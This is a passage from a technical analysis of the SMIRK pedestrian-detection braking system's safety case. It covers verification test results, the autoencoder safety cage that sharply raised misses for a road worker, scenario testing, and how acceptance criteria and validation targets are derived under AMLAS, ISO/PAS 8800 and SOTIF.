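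The choice was also weak because the only object in those images was the cylinder, which the network had already seen in training. The threshold therefore reflects how well the network ignores a familiar object. Anyone who doubts the value can retest the detector at any threshold with a command that RISE published.

### When a correctly detected pedestrian counts as a false positive

Besides the oversized box with an IoU of 0.4, Borg and colleagues show a box much smaller than the labelled one, with an IoU of 0.3. Its IoU was also below the limit of 0.5, so the test recorded a false positive even though the network had found the pedestrian.

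Borg and colleagues suspect that the label was the cause. A single pixel of the person was probably visible below the arm, and including it extended the labelled box far downward. The label met the data requirements, one of which is that every box include the entire pedestrian.

A badly fitting box appears to count as both a false positive and a miss, which makes both error rates slightly too high. The project defines a miss as an image with a pedestrian and no predicted box. But the correct detections and misses add up to exactly the number of images with a pedestrian, so the misses must also include pedestrians with badly fitting boxes.

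Newcomers to the project found these definitions hard to grasp, and Borg and colleagues recommend training the whole team in them. They also use "false positive" only when describing the model and "ghost braking" when describing the car.

### The independent test

Hawkins and colleagues want testers to be more independent the more critical the model is. For SMIRK, the engineering firm Semcon led the training and another firm, Infotiv, led the verification. Infotiv's engineers, who had no part in developing the model, ran it on 208,884 images.

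The table gives the results for the detector alone, without the anomaly detector.

| | Limit | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.18% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.13% |

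The detector found the person in 99.9% of the images that contain a pedestrian. The first row understates this because its measure also counts the 5,880 images without one. The detector did as well on the verification data as on the internal test data, so the new figures caused no general drop in performance.

The false-positive rate was twice the limit on the verification data and four times the limit on the internal test data. Adding the anomaly detector brought the rate within the limit.

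In the published counts, the scenarios with cubes and pyramids supplied only 708 of the 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, but 306 of the 330 false positives. (Borg and colleagues attribute the 330 about equally to pyramids and children, which fits the count for all distances better.) The cube and pyramid scenarios produced 43 false positives per 100 images, compared with 60 per 100 for the spheres and cones in the internal test data. A single image can start the braking in SMIRK's design, so a car that relied on this detector alone would very probably brake for a pyramid.

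With a quarter as many object images, the same detector would have scored about 0.06% and passed. Its trouble with objects fits the shortage of negative examples in training, where one kind of object appeared in about one in 400 images.

### Slices

Scoring slices of the test data separately reveals some differences in performance that an average hides. Borg and colleagues scored the whole verification set and eight slices of it, some chosen for technical factors, such as distance and walking speed, and others for fairness.

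Pedestrian detectors often perform poorly when part of the person is hidden. SMIRK's ODD has nothing for a pedestrian to stand behind, so the occlusion slice consists of people partly outside the image as they enter or leave the camera's view. The detector missed 165 of the 1,031, or 16%.

There were also exactly 165 misses among the images within 50 metres. People at the edge of the picture are close to the car, so these are almost certainly the same misses. If so, the average of 0.18% combines a miss rate of 16% at the edge with no misses anywhere else.

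This may be tolerable for a braking system, because a person half a metre wide walking at 1 metre a second comes fully into view within half a second, and the detector then finds them. But half a second matters if the person steps out just ahead of the car. SMIRK passed because the team applied the 7% limit to all images within 50 metres combined. The detector would have failed if they had applied the limit to each set of conditions separately, as Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend.

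The child appears in a third of the verification images but accounts for 4,126 of the 4,255 misses. In nearly all of these misses, the child was more than 80 metres away, where the numerical limits do not apply. At that range the detector missed the child in about a quarter of the images. These misses could still matter, because SMIRK may need to recognise a person up to 94 metres away if that person is running towards the car.

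Borg and colleagues attribute the misses to the small number of pixels that a distant child fills. That is plausible, but the child was also the only type of body that the network had never trained on, and the test cannot separate the two causes. The team could separate them by comparing the child with adults who fill the same number of pixels, or by adding other children to the training data.

Slices reveal only the differences that somebody thought to label. Sorting pedestrians by age and sex would not have revealed that two production cars failed to slow down for those wearing reflective strips.

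### What formal verification can add

Testers can't try every possible image. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a certain property for every input in a defined range. AMLAS allows teams to use formal verification alongside testing or instead of it, as long as they verify each ML safety requirement by at least one method.

The usual property is *local robustness*. For a network $f$ that sorts images into classes, an image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the proof establishes that

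$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

In words, the answer stays the same for every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. A detector gives several outputs for each box, so the property needs adapting. *ROSAR* (2024), a method for making sonar object detectors more robust, counts the property as violated if noise within the limit lowers the object-presence score below its threshold or changes the predicted class. If the property does not hold, the verification tool can often supply an image that violates it, which developers can use to improve the model.

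A proof of this kind covers infinitely many images, but all of them are nearly identical to one original. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that it helps much with cameras. An engineer who knows that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 still doesn't know how well it will perform in rain. A tester can get a more useful result by gradually blurring the test images to imitate dirt on the lens and recording the level of blur at which the detector starts to fail.

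Formal verification works better when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Researchers proved that it does not give inconsistent alerts within the same region, which is a property of the aircraft's behaviour rather than of pixels.

Network size is the other obstacle. *ROSAR* describes verifying detectors as large as YOLOX, a relative of SMIRK's network, as infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. More recently, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual competition with eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. The object detector in those problems was a cut-down YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while SMIRK's camera images have more than 130 times as many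 pixels.

The following year's competition still used a reduced detector. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a YOLOv2, a 2016 design, with a much smaller network for extracting image features. Another problem used a network for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Competition problems do not mark the limit of what is possible, but a carmaker should not plan on a proof for a full-size pedestrian detector. *ROSAR* offers a less demanding substitute, which is to search for a small change that fools the network. Finding one proves that the network has a weakness, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

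### The data set life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set as something a team engineers, with its own V-model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2025) explains how a team can apply this approach. SMIRK is older than ISO/PAS 8800, but most of the steps have a counterpart in the project.

| Step | What the team does | Closest counterpart in SMIRK |
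|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives them from the AI safety requirements and the ODD | 20 data requirements |
| Design | Decides what to collect, simulate and label | Eight figures, five objects and their movements |
| Implementation | Collects and labels the data | Scripts that generate images and labels |
| Verification | Checks the data against the requirements | Automatic checks, for instance that every box lies inside its image |
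| Validation | Checks that the data suit their intended use | Comparison with Swedish accident statistics |
| Maintenance | Updates the data as conditions change | A colour check on any images added later |

The vocabulary can cause confusion. AMLAS uses "data validation" for checking data against the requirements, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls verification. In AMLAS, "verification data" means the data used to test the model.

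Alongside these steps, the team analyses what could be wrong with the data, using the same methods as for the vehicle. For example, it might apply the guide word "less" and ask what would happen if the data included too few pedestrians at night. ISO gives this analysis about six pages, and data verification and validation about one page each. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, each AI safety requirement also needs a two-way link to its data requirements. Checking the links in both directions would have exposed the missing column in SMIRK's matrix.

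Abbaspour and colleagues list nine data properties in place of the four in AMLAS: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The most useful addition is independence, which means that no information leaks between data sets, as can happen when neighbouring frames of a video end up in both training and testing. AMLAS also requires the sets to be separate, but does not list this as a data property.

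Leakage can be hard to notice. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test drives often pass through the same places. When the researchers split the data so that training and test drives covered different places, the scores of systems that draw road maps dropped significantly. SMIRK's three data sets use different human figures, which prevents leakage through the people, but all three show the same surroundings. Abbaspour and colleagues count shared surroundings as a common violation of independence. This does less harm in SMIRK than it would in a real car, because the ODD contains hardly any other surroundings.

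### Judging whether a data set is sufficient

Abbaspour and colleagues think existing standards give only high-level guidance on data, so they turn the properties into requirements that a program can check. In one example, the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails. In another, labelled pedestrians must be no more than 70% hidden, so one who is 70.1% hidden fails.

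These checks catch mistakes, such as 1,500 images that never reached the labelers, but they are much weaker evidence that the data are sufficient. Ten thousand images of one street would pass the first check. The second sets only a maximum, so a data set in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass. Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD but do not show how to calculate this.

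For test data, the calculation behind the 368 rainy drives also works in reverse. If a detector passes on all of $n$ independent examples, a team can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Another example requirement calls for at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. If every frame were independent, a perfect result would show that the failure rate is below 0.14%. But if the frames came from 20 drives and the detector either handled a whole drive or failed on it, a perfect result would show only that it fails on fewer than 14% of drives.

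SMIRK's verification data contain more than 200,000 images but only three people. Even if those three were a random sample of pedestrians and the detector had recognised them every time, the team could conclude only that it fails on fewer than 63% of people. Requirements for data set size should therefore cover the number of different people, places and days as well as the number of images.

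## Integrating the model and rejecting unfamiliar input

On its own, SMIRK's detector exceeded the false-positive limit in both tests, so the project could meet the limit only by adding checks around the detector. Such checks belong to stage 6 of AMLAS, in which the team integrates the model into the system and tests the whole system.

### Designing for a model that makes mistakes

Stage 6 assumes that any ML model will sometimes be wrong. The team has to design the rest of the system so that the system stays acceptably safe when the model makes expected mistakes, and repeat this work every time the model is updated.

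The team records the expected errors in the erroneous behaviour log. The entries come mainly from earlier tests and cover both bad input to the model, such as sensor noise, and bad output. The safety argument must then show that the system will detect these errors in use and respond to them safely enough.

The AMLAS guidance gives two examples of how a system can tolerate a detector's errors. In the first, the detector loses someone it has already found, and the system can ignore a gap of a few images because people do not suddenly disappear. In the second, the detector has to be right only 80% of the time because the system uses the majority result from a series of images. With five images and independent errors, a 20% error rate per image would fall to about 6%. Errors in successive images are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

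The team also has to keep checking the model's assumptions while the system is running. If a detector is only for daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Another assumption is that the network will run fast enough on the car's processor, since a network that is fast enough on a developer's computer may be too slow in a car.

Borg and colleagues published a log for SMIRK with three main entries: the detector does worse on people partly outside the picture, it also does worse on distant children, and the anomaly detector is unreliable at close range.

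### How the safety cage works

SMIRK's checks form a *safety cage*, which rejects implausible output and input unlike the training data (*out-of-distribution* input). The cage acts only after the pedestrian detector has reported a person. It can cancel a detection but not add one, so it can reduce ghost braking only at the risk of missing more pedestrians.

The main check is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes roughly 30,700 values into 1,024. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild familiar-looking people well and unfamiliar objects badly. The difference between the original values $x_i$ and the rebuilt values $x'_i$ gives the *reconstruction error*:

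$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

SMIRK rejects the object if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 6% of the full range.

Borg and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.004 because, at about that value, the number of rejected images in their tuning data equalled the number of images showing a cylinder, the only non-pedestrian object in the development data. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of the development images, which would be about 64 of the 27,843 used for tuning. With these numbers equal, the cage wrongly rejects one pedestrian image for every cylinder image it accepts. This rule gives the two mistakes equal weight, although the hazard workshop had rated missed pedestrians and ghost braking differently. The tuning images also showed only the three adults on whom the autoencoder had trained,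 so they could not be used to test how the cage handles images of anyone else.

The autoencoder comes from Alibi Detect, an open-source library. RISE states that the project gives no safety assurance for external tools, so a carmaker would have to supply that assurance itself.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone took up so little of the image that it barely changed the reconstruction error. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

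That choice solved the problem with cones but removed the check on the surroundings. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine several views of the image. A road car would need such a design, or a separate light sensor, to detect that it has left its ODD.

SMIRK switches the autoencoder off for objects within 10 metres of the car. At that range, the reconstruction errors for cylinders and people overlapped too much to tell them apart, probably because few training images showed anyone so close. The team compared cut-offs of 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres. The 30-metre cut-off separated the two best, but it would have left the autoencoder off for much of the car's approach, so the team chose 10.

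This gap mainly affects objects that first enter the car's path within 10 metres, which have to pass only the detector and the rule engine. A car approaching a stationary cone at more than 9 km/h reaches the four-second point more than 10 metres away, so the autoencoder can normally reject the cone before the car gets that close. SMIRK then keeps that decision for every later image.

The rule engine applies hand-written plausibility rules as the last check. An assessor can easily understand these rules, but they don't reject physically possible objects such as a cube on the road, so the autoencoder has to do most of the rejecting.

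### Fewer false alarms, more missed people

The table shows the effect of the autoencoder on the verification data. The figures leave out the rule engine.

| | Written limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| Found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
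| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(One of the published tables gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres, but only 2,927 agrees with the others.)

As the team intended, the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. The remaining 23 false positives were badly fitting boxes around real people, so braking would still be right.

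But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false positive it removed. This ratio means little, because 97% of the images contain a pedestrian and very few contain an object. The more important result is that misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold and the component still passed, because the 7% limit is so loose.

The objects were also easy to reject because they were all plain grey shapes that looked nothing like a person. The result is no evidence that the cage would reject a tree stump, a shop dummy or a life-size picture of a person on the back of a van.

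### One figure accounts for most of the new misses

AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* lists the road worker as a male construction worker. He is the only man in the verification data, so the published results for men cover only him. The next table splits the misses by person. The two rates marked "about" are estimates calculated from the published tables and do not appear in the safety case.

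| | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the autoencoder | Added | Miss rate within 50 m with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 | 13 | About 0.3% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 | 0.8% |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 | About 8.5% |
| All | 4,255 | 7,017 | 2,762 | 3.2% |

(The first two columns each add up to one less than the published total.)

The worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. Before the team added the autoencoder, he was the person the detector missed least often.

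His rate within 50 metres takes a few steps to work out:

1. All 2,762 added misses lie within 50 metres, since the count of misses beyond that distance does not change.
2. There are 2,927 misses within 50 metres in total, and the child accounts for 249 of them. That leaves 2,678 for the worker and the woman.
3. The woman has at most 87 of those, so the worker has at least 2,591. He has at most 2,600, his total at all distances.
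4. The published slice of close images contains 92,028, of which 30,731 belong to the child. The other 61,297 belong to the worker and the woman.
5. Both of them went through the same 616 movements, so each should have about half, or 30,650 images.

Dividing 2,591 by 30,650 gives 8.5%. Counting only images in which the person is visible would give about 9%. The last step's estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because the worker's rate falls below 7% only if he has more than 60% of the images.

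So the component exceeds the 7% limit for one of the three people in the test. Borg and colleagues applied that limit to the whole data set, and on that basis the component passes. It would fail under the approach of Shahbeigi and colleagues, who apply the limits to each set of conditions separately. Under SMIRK's robustness requirements, the component must also identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. That requirement has no numerical limit, but a component that misses one person about 30 times as often as another seems unlikely to meet it.

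Borg and colleagues looked closely at one group, children, which they called the most troublesome slice. They analysed children at four ranges of distance and showed that the detector on its own met every limit for them. With the autoencoder in place, the worker was missed about ten times as often as the child within 50 metres, but the worker does not appear in the log of erroneous behaviour. AI Sweden describes the safety case as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals, which is too strong.

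The likely cause is the worker's clothing. The three adults in the training data wore casual or office clothes, so the autoencoder had not learned to reconstruct anything else. The training data didn't include the child either, but stretching every box to the same proportions removes most of the difference in size between a child and an adult. Nobody has tested this explanation. Clothing may also not be the only cause, because the autoencoder rejected about 2% of the correct detections of running people and 1% of those of walking people.

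In a sense, the cage worked as specified, since it is meant to reject input that does not resemble the training data, and the worker does not resemble that data. But the project's own list of people who may appear in the ODD includes road workers. A cage of this kind cannot distinguish something that does not belong on the road from someone whom the developers left out of the training data.

The developers' internal test data did not reveal the problem. The data show a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual, and the autoencoder added only 21 misses on them. The problem appeared only because the verification data contained a person in a different kind of clothing. Even then, the average hid it, because nobody compared the slices with and without the autoencoder.

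### What a wrong rejection means for the car

The autoencoder did not reject anyone more than 50 metres away. A car driving faster than 45 km/h is still more than 50 metres from a stationary person when it is four seconds away from them, so it would normally start to brake before the cage could cause a miss. The extra misses matter for slower cars and for people who step into the road less than 50 metres ahead.

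In those cases, the outcome depends on the first image, because a rejection is permanent. If the worker's rate of 8.5% held for first images, SMIRK would fail to brake for about one road worker in 12, and those workers' safety would depend on the driver. The true share may be lower if the testers also made rejections permanent, because a single early mistake would then have counted as a miss in every later image of that person.

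Permanent rejection prevents a later image from correcting an earlier one, unlike the majority vote in the AMLAS example. It makes ghost braking less likely, because a cone that has been rejected once can't later be mistaken for a person. A vote over five images could correct the wrongful rejection of a person, but the car would have to wait for at least three images before braking, and at 70 km/h it would travel about 4 metres further in that time.

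The rule also depends on the ODD. Borg and colleagues could adopt it because no SMIRK scene contains more than one object. With several people on the road, the software would have to track which one it had rejected, or a mistake about one person could cancel the braking for another. A team could try this on MoreSMIRK, a newer data set from the University of Gothenburg. According to AI Sweden, it contains 104 simulated sequences in which groups of up to three people cross from either side.

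The obvious repair is to return to stage 3 and collect images of people in many more kinds of clothing. RISE has published the command for training and evaluating the anomaly detector, so anyone with access to the data can try this. Raising the threshold above 0.004 would be quicker, but the detector would accept more objects. Either way, the team would need new human figures for the next independent test because the worker would no longer be unfamiliar.

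### The limit on repeated misses

The cage also led to more bad sequences under the five-image rule. The detector alone produced 201 out of 152,395 (0.13%), well within the written limit of 1%. With the autoencoder, the count rose to 3,499 out of 152,090 (2.3%), which passed only because the results use a limit of 3% instead.

The mismatch does not look like a slip in a single draft, because what appears to be an earlier version of Borg and colleagues' text already had the stricter limit, and the 2023 journal version still combines that limit with the 3% in the results.

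The looser figure may be justified, but a safety case has to state the reason. If a team changes a limit after seeing that the component cannot meet it, the limit is no longer a test of the component. An assessor would want to know when the project adopted the 3% figure and who approved it.

The average probably understates the worker's rate here too. If the new bad sequences are split among the three people in the same way as the new misses, about 6% of his sequences break the rule, which is twice the looser limit.

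### Testing the whole system

After integration, AMLAS requires the team to run the system through a set of operational scenarios and compare its behaviour with the system safety requirements. For SMIRK this meant driving the simulated car towards people and objects and recording whether it braked.

Borg and colleagues varied six things in the pedestrian scenarios: the figure, the starting side, the distance, the walking speed, the angle and the speed of the car. Each had three to six values, which gives 2,430 combinations. The object scenarios add 324, for a total of 2,754. To avoid running them all, the team used *pairwise testing*, in which a program picks a small set of scenarios so that every pair of values occurs at least once. This produced 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with objects.

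The published scenarios fall slightly short of the planned coverage. Six figures and five angles make 30 pairs, but each of the 25 scenarios can cover only one pair, and together they cover 21. Only one person, the woman in business clothes, heads straight towards the car. None of the 13 object scenarios has an object that stands still or starts on the road, although the plan included both, so the simplest case of ghost braking, a cone standing in the lane, is missing. In about half of the pedestrian scenarios, the car's starting speed in the results is outside the planned range.

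SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios as soon as the radar software reported a time to collision below four seconds. It did not brake for any non-pedestrian object. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to every numerical value. The detector took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, within the required limit of 100 milliseconds, though a processor in a real car might be slower.

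Two of the 25 runs ended in a collision:

| | Person starts | Car's speed at the start | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman running towards the car | 20 m away | 57.6 km/h | 57.6 km/h |
| Woman walking diagonally towards the car | 15 m away | 39.6 km/h | 11.2 km/h |

Both counted as passes because the test checked only whether SMIRK started to brake, in line with the system safety requirement. A car can therefore pass even if it hits a pedestrian at practically full speed. Counting every collision as a failure would also be wrong, because sometimes it is physically impossible for the car to stop in the distance available.

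The short distances do not fully explain the two collisions. A car braking firmly (at 8 m/s²) from the first moment would have slowed to about 12 km/h before reaching the running woman and stopped several metres short of the walking one, so something must have delayed or weakened the braking. The radar may have needed time to recognise that an object was approaching. The tests would not show this, because they measure the delay from the moment the radar software raises the alarm. A better criterion would compare the speed at impact with the lowest speed the brakes could have achieved, and treat any large difference as a failure that needs investigating.

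If the radar was late, the fault lies outside the learned component, and that component's safety case is unaffected. But a delay is equally dangerous to a person on the road whichever part causes it, so a vehicle project also needs the wider SOTIF work.

The system tests also could not have settled the question about the road worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked at once in all four. If the cage rejected him in 8.5% of first images, SMIRK would still have about a 70% chance of braking at once every time.

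### From the simulator to the road

When a team tests in a simulator, AMLAS requires evidence that the simulator represents the real operating environment well enough. SMIRK does not need this evidence because the simulator is its operating environment. However, Borg and colleagues note that every pedestrian in the simulation has the same radar signature and every object has the same simple spherical one. They accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

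Work on recorded traffic suggests that a rejection threshold does not transfer easily between conditions. In Patel and Jung's lidar tests, a threshold set in clear weather let through a larger share of wrong detections on rainy drives, though the rain may not have been the cause. Their detector discards low-confidence results, while SMIRK uses an autoencoder, but both methods rely on a threshold that the developers choose under one set of conditions.

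For a real car, AMLAS recommends testing on the actual system wherever possible, or at least connecting the real hardware to a simulated world. Experienced drivers test the car on a track before it goes on public roads. Another option is a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in a car and processes real camera images while another system stays in control. This would suit a safety cage well, because engineers could collect every detection the cage cancelled and count how many of the images showed a person, sorted by clothing, posture and light. They would need a separate way to find people the detector itself missed, because the cage never receives those images.

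## Estimating the risk from unforeseen scenarios, before and after release

Every SMIRK test used a scenario that somebody had written down. Clause 11 of SOTIF also requires a team to judge the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed (area 3), but AMLAS has no stage for this.

A team cannot stage a scenario it has not imagined, but it can drive for a long time in ordinary traffic and count the hazardous events. If there are none, the unlisted scenarios that would cause one must be fairly rare. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the industry association ASAM, describes the aim as making the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios "sufficiently low". The acceptance criterion defines what counts as low enough, and the *validation target* is the amount of testing a team accepts as evidence that the criterion has been met.

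### Grounds for an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as one accident per given number of kilometres, or a comparison with something drivers can already handle. For example, ISO's 2021 draft suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, list four grounds that ISO 21448 accepts for a numerical criterion. The first, often called GAMAB (a French acronym), is that the new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. This is easy to defend because people already live with the old risk and there are usually records of it. It is less useful when no comparable system exists. "Overall" also permits trade-offs, so a braking system that saves ten drivers and kills five more pedestrians could pass.

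A *positive risk balance* means that the system causes less harm than human drivers. The public benefit is obvious, but the benchmark is hard to set. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) point out that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The average also includes drunk drivers, and alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. A car that only matches the average is therefore more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

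Under the principle *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), the team keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. ALARP is the only one of the four grounds that requires a team to make a cheap improvement even after it has beaten the benchmark, but it doesn't produce a number until somebody decides how much a prevented death is worth. The last ground, *minimum endogenous mortality*, limits the added risk to a small fraction of the death rate in the healthiest age group. This protects individuals regardless of how dangerous driving already is.

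In practice, the available data influence the choice. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), current approaches rely heavily on databases of fatal crashes and on recordings of everyday driving. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest a separate limit on the crash rate for each level of severity, so that a drop in minor crashes cannot offset a rise in deaths.

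ISO 21448 also requires, in a second condition that Putze and colleagues quote from clause 7, that no known scenario could create an unreasonable risk "for specific road users". An average cannot show that this condition is met. The condition would apply to the SMIRK road worker, whom the component missed at close range about ten times as often as the child.

Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all allow a purely qualitative assessment. Civil aviation is stricter and limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

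### From the criterion to a validation target

Suppose hazardous events happen at random with a constant average rate $r$ per hour. The number of events in $T$ hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-rT}$$

A team that sees no events wants to rule out a rate of $r$ or more with confidence $C$, for example 95%. It therefore needs to drive long enough that a system with rate $r$ would get through without an event at most 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-rT} = 1-C$ and solving for $T$ gives

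$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the team needs three times the average interval it will tolerate between events. The same formula works for miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the US death rate. With $r$ at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it. They also worked out harder cases, in which some crashes happen and the developer wants to measure the rate or prove an improvement.

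| What the developer wants to show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

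*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind, including RAND's, approximate crash counts with a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure is unaffected because it is calculated from the exact probability of seeing no events. The objection also matters little for RAND's multi-billion-mile figures, because a test of that length would include dozens of deaths.

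Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone before release. That still holds for deaths, but after release a large fleet can now collect the 275 million miles in the first row. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's driverless taxis had passed 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months, and 11 billion in about a century.

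The zero-event test also often fails systems that meet the limit. A system with half the tolerable rate has only a 22% chance of finishing without an event. To pass nine times out of ten, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. A team can plan for this by allowing one event and driving further, which raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million. It has to decide this in advance, because if it extends the test only after an event occurs, the actual confidence is below 95%.

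### Breaking the risk into parts

Counting accidents takes so long because accidents are rare. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 contains a way to count something more frequent. In the 2021 draft, the example is ghost braking. Most ghost braking injures nobody, so a project can tolerate it more often than it can tolerate accidents. In the calculation that Putze and colleagues describe, the tolerable accident rate $A$ is the product of four factors:

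$$A = R \times p_{\text{exposed}} \times p_{\text{uncontrolled}} \times p_{\text{severe}}$$

Here $R$ is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other three factors are the probabilities that someone is exposed when it happens, that nobody regains control, and that the result is severe.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from ISO. Suppose a project tolerates one serious accident per 100 million hours from ghost braking, or $10^{-8}$ per hour. Another car is following closely 5% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions are serious. Then

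$$R = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour}$$

The project can tolerate one ghost braking in 5,000 hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it needs about 15,000 hours without one, which twenty cars driving eight hours a day could complete in about three months. Testing for accidents directly would take 300 million hours.

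A figure like this helps to check the requirements on the model. If errors were independent, a car whose detector was at SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false positives per image would brake wrongly on about 4% of its approaches to a cone. It would stay within one ghost braking in 5,000 hours only if it approached a cone or something similar less than once in 200 hours. Anyone who drives past roadworks will approach cones far more often than that. The borrowed limit is therefore too loose for this target, unless the safety cage removes most of the errors.

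The saving from 300 million hours to 15,000 rests entirely on the three probabilities. Small changes in them, or in what the formula covers, have a large effect:

| Assumption | Tolerable ghost braking per hour | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15,000 |
| The driver behind fails to avoid a collision in 40% of cases | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 60,000 |
| All three probabilities are twice as high | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 120,000 |
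| The driver behind can never avoid a collision | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 150,000 |

The last row is plausible. SMIRK's hazard workshop judged that a driver could almost never control ghost braking, although it considered the driver of the braking car, not the driver behind.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

Putze and colleagues found three flaws in the ISO formula itself. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not only on the previous step. For example, low sun may make the camera detect a person who is not there and also dazzle the driver behind. The 10% measured in ordinary traffic would then be too low for the moments when the car brakes for no reason, and the second row of the table may be more accurate.

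Second, several behaviours can lead to the same injury. Putze and colleagues give the example of a truck with ice sheets on its roof. An automated car may follow the truck too closely because it doesn't recognise the danger, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either behaviour can end with ice hitting the car, so the two have to share one acceptance criterion. Their corrected version sums the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. If ten behaviours shared the $10^{-8}$ equally, each would need 150,000 hours of driving, though the same hours could count for all ten.

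The third flaw is that the annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data and the same for every car. A car that uses motorways more often will meet more trucks, and one that brakes late leaves less room for the driver behind. Putze and colleagues want each value validated for the system in question, or at least a reason why that is unnecessary. Their sum still covers only identified combinations, so it cannot replace test drives to find the others.

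The test driving also has to resemble real use. If a tenth of real driving takes place in rain but the cars are tested only in dry weather, 15,000 hours of testing provide no evidence about driving in rain. Even a test with the right share of rain would include only 1,500 wet hours. If no event occurred in those hours, the team could conclude only that the rate in rain is below one in 500 hours, ten times the overall limit. Repeated drives along the same roads add even less evidence, for the same reason that thousands of images of three people provide little evidence about pedestrians in general.

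Finally, the formula assumes the system stays the same. Waymo released new driving software on 20 August 2025, had it in wide use by mid-September and replaced it in the first half of November. In those roughly eight weeks of wide use, the fleet drove about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, a limit about 17 times the human rate. If every release counts as a new system, no release stays on the road long enough for anyone to demonstrate its death rate.

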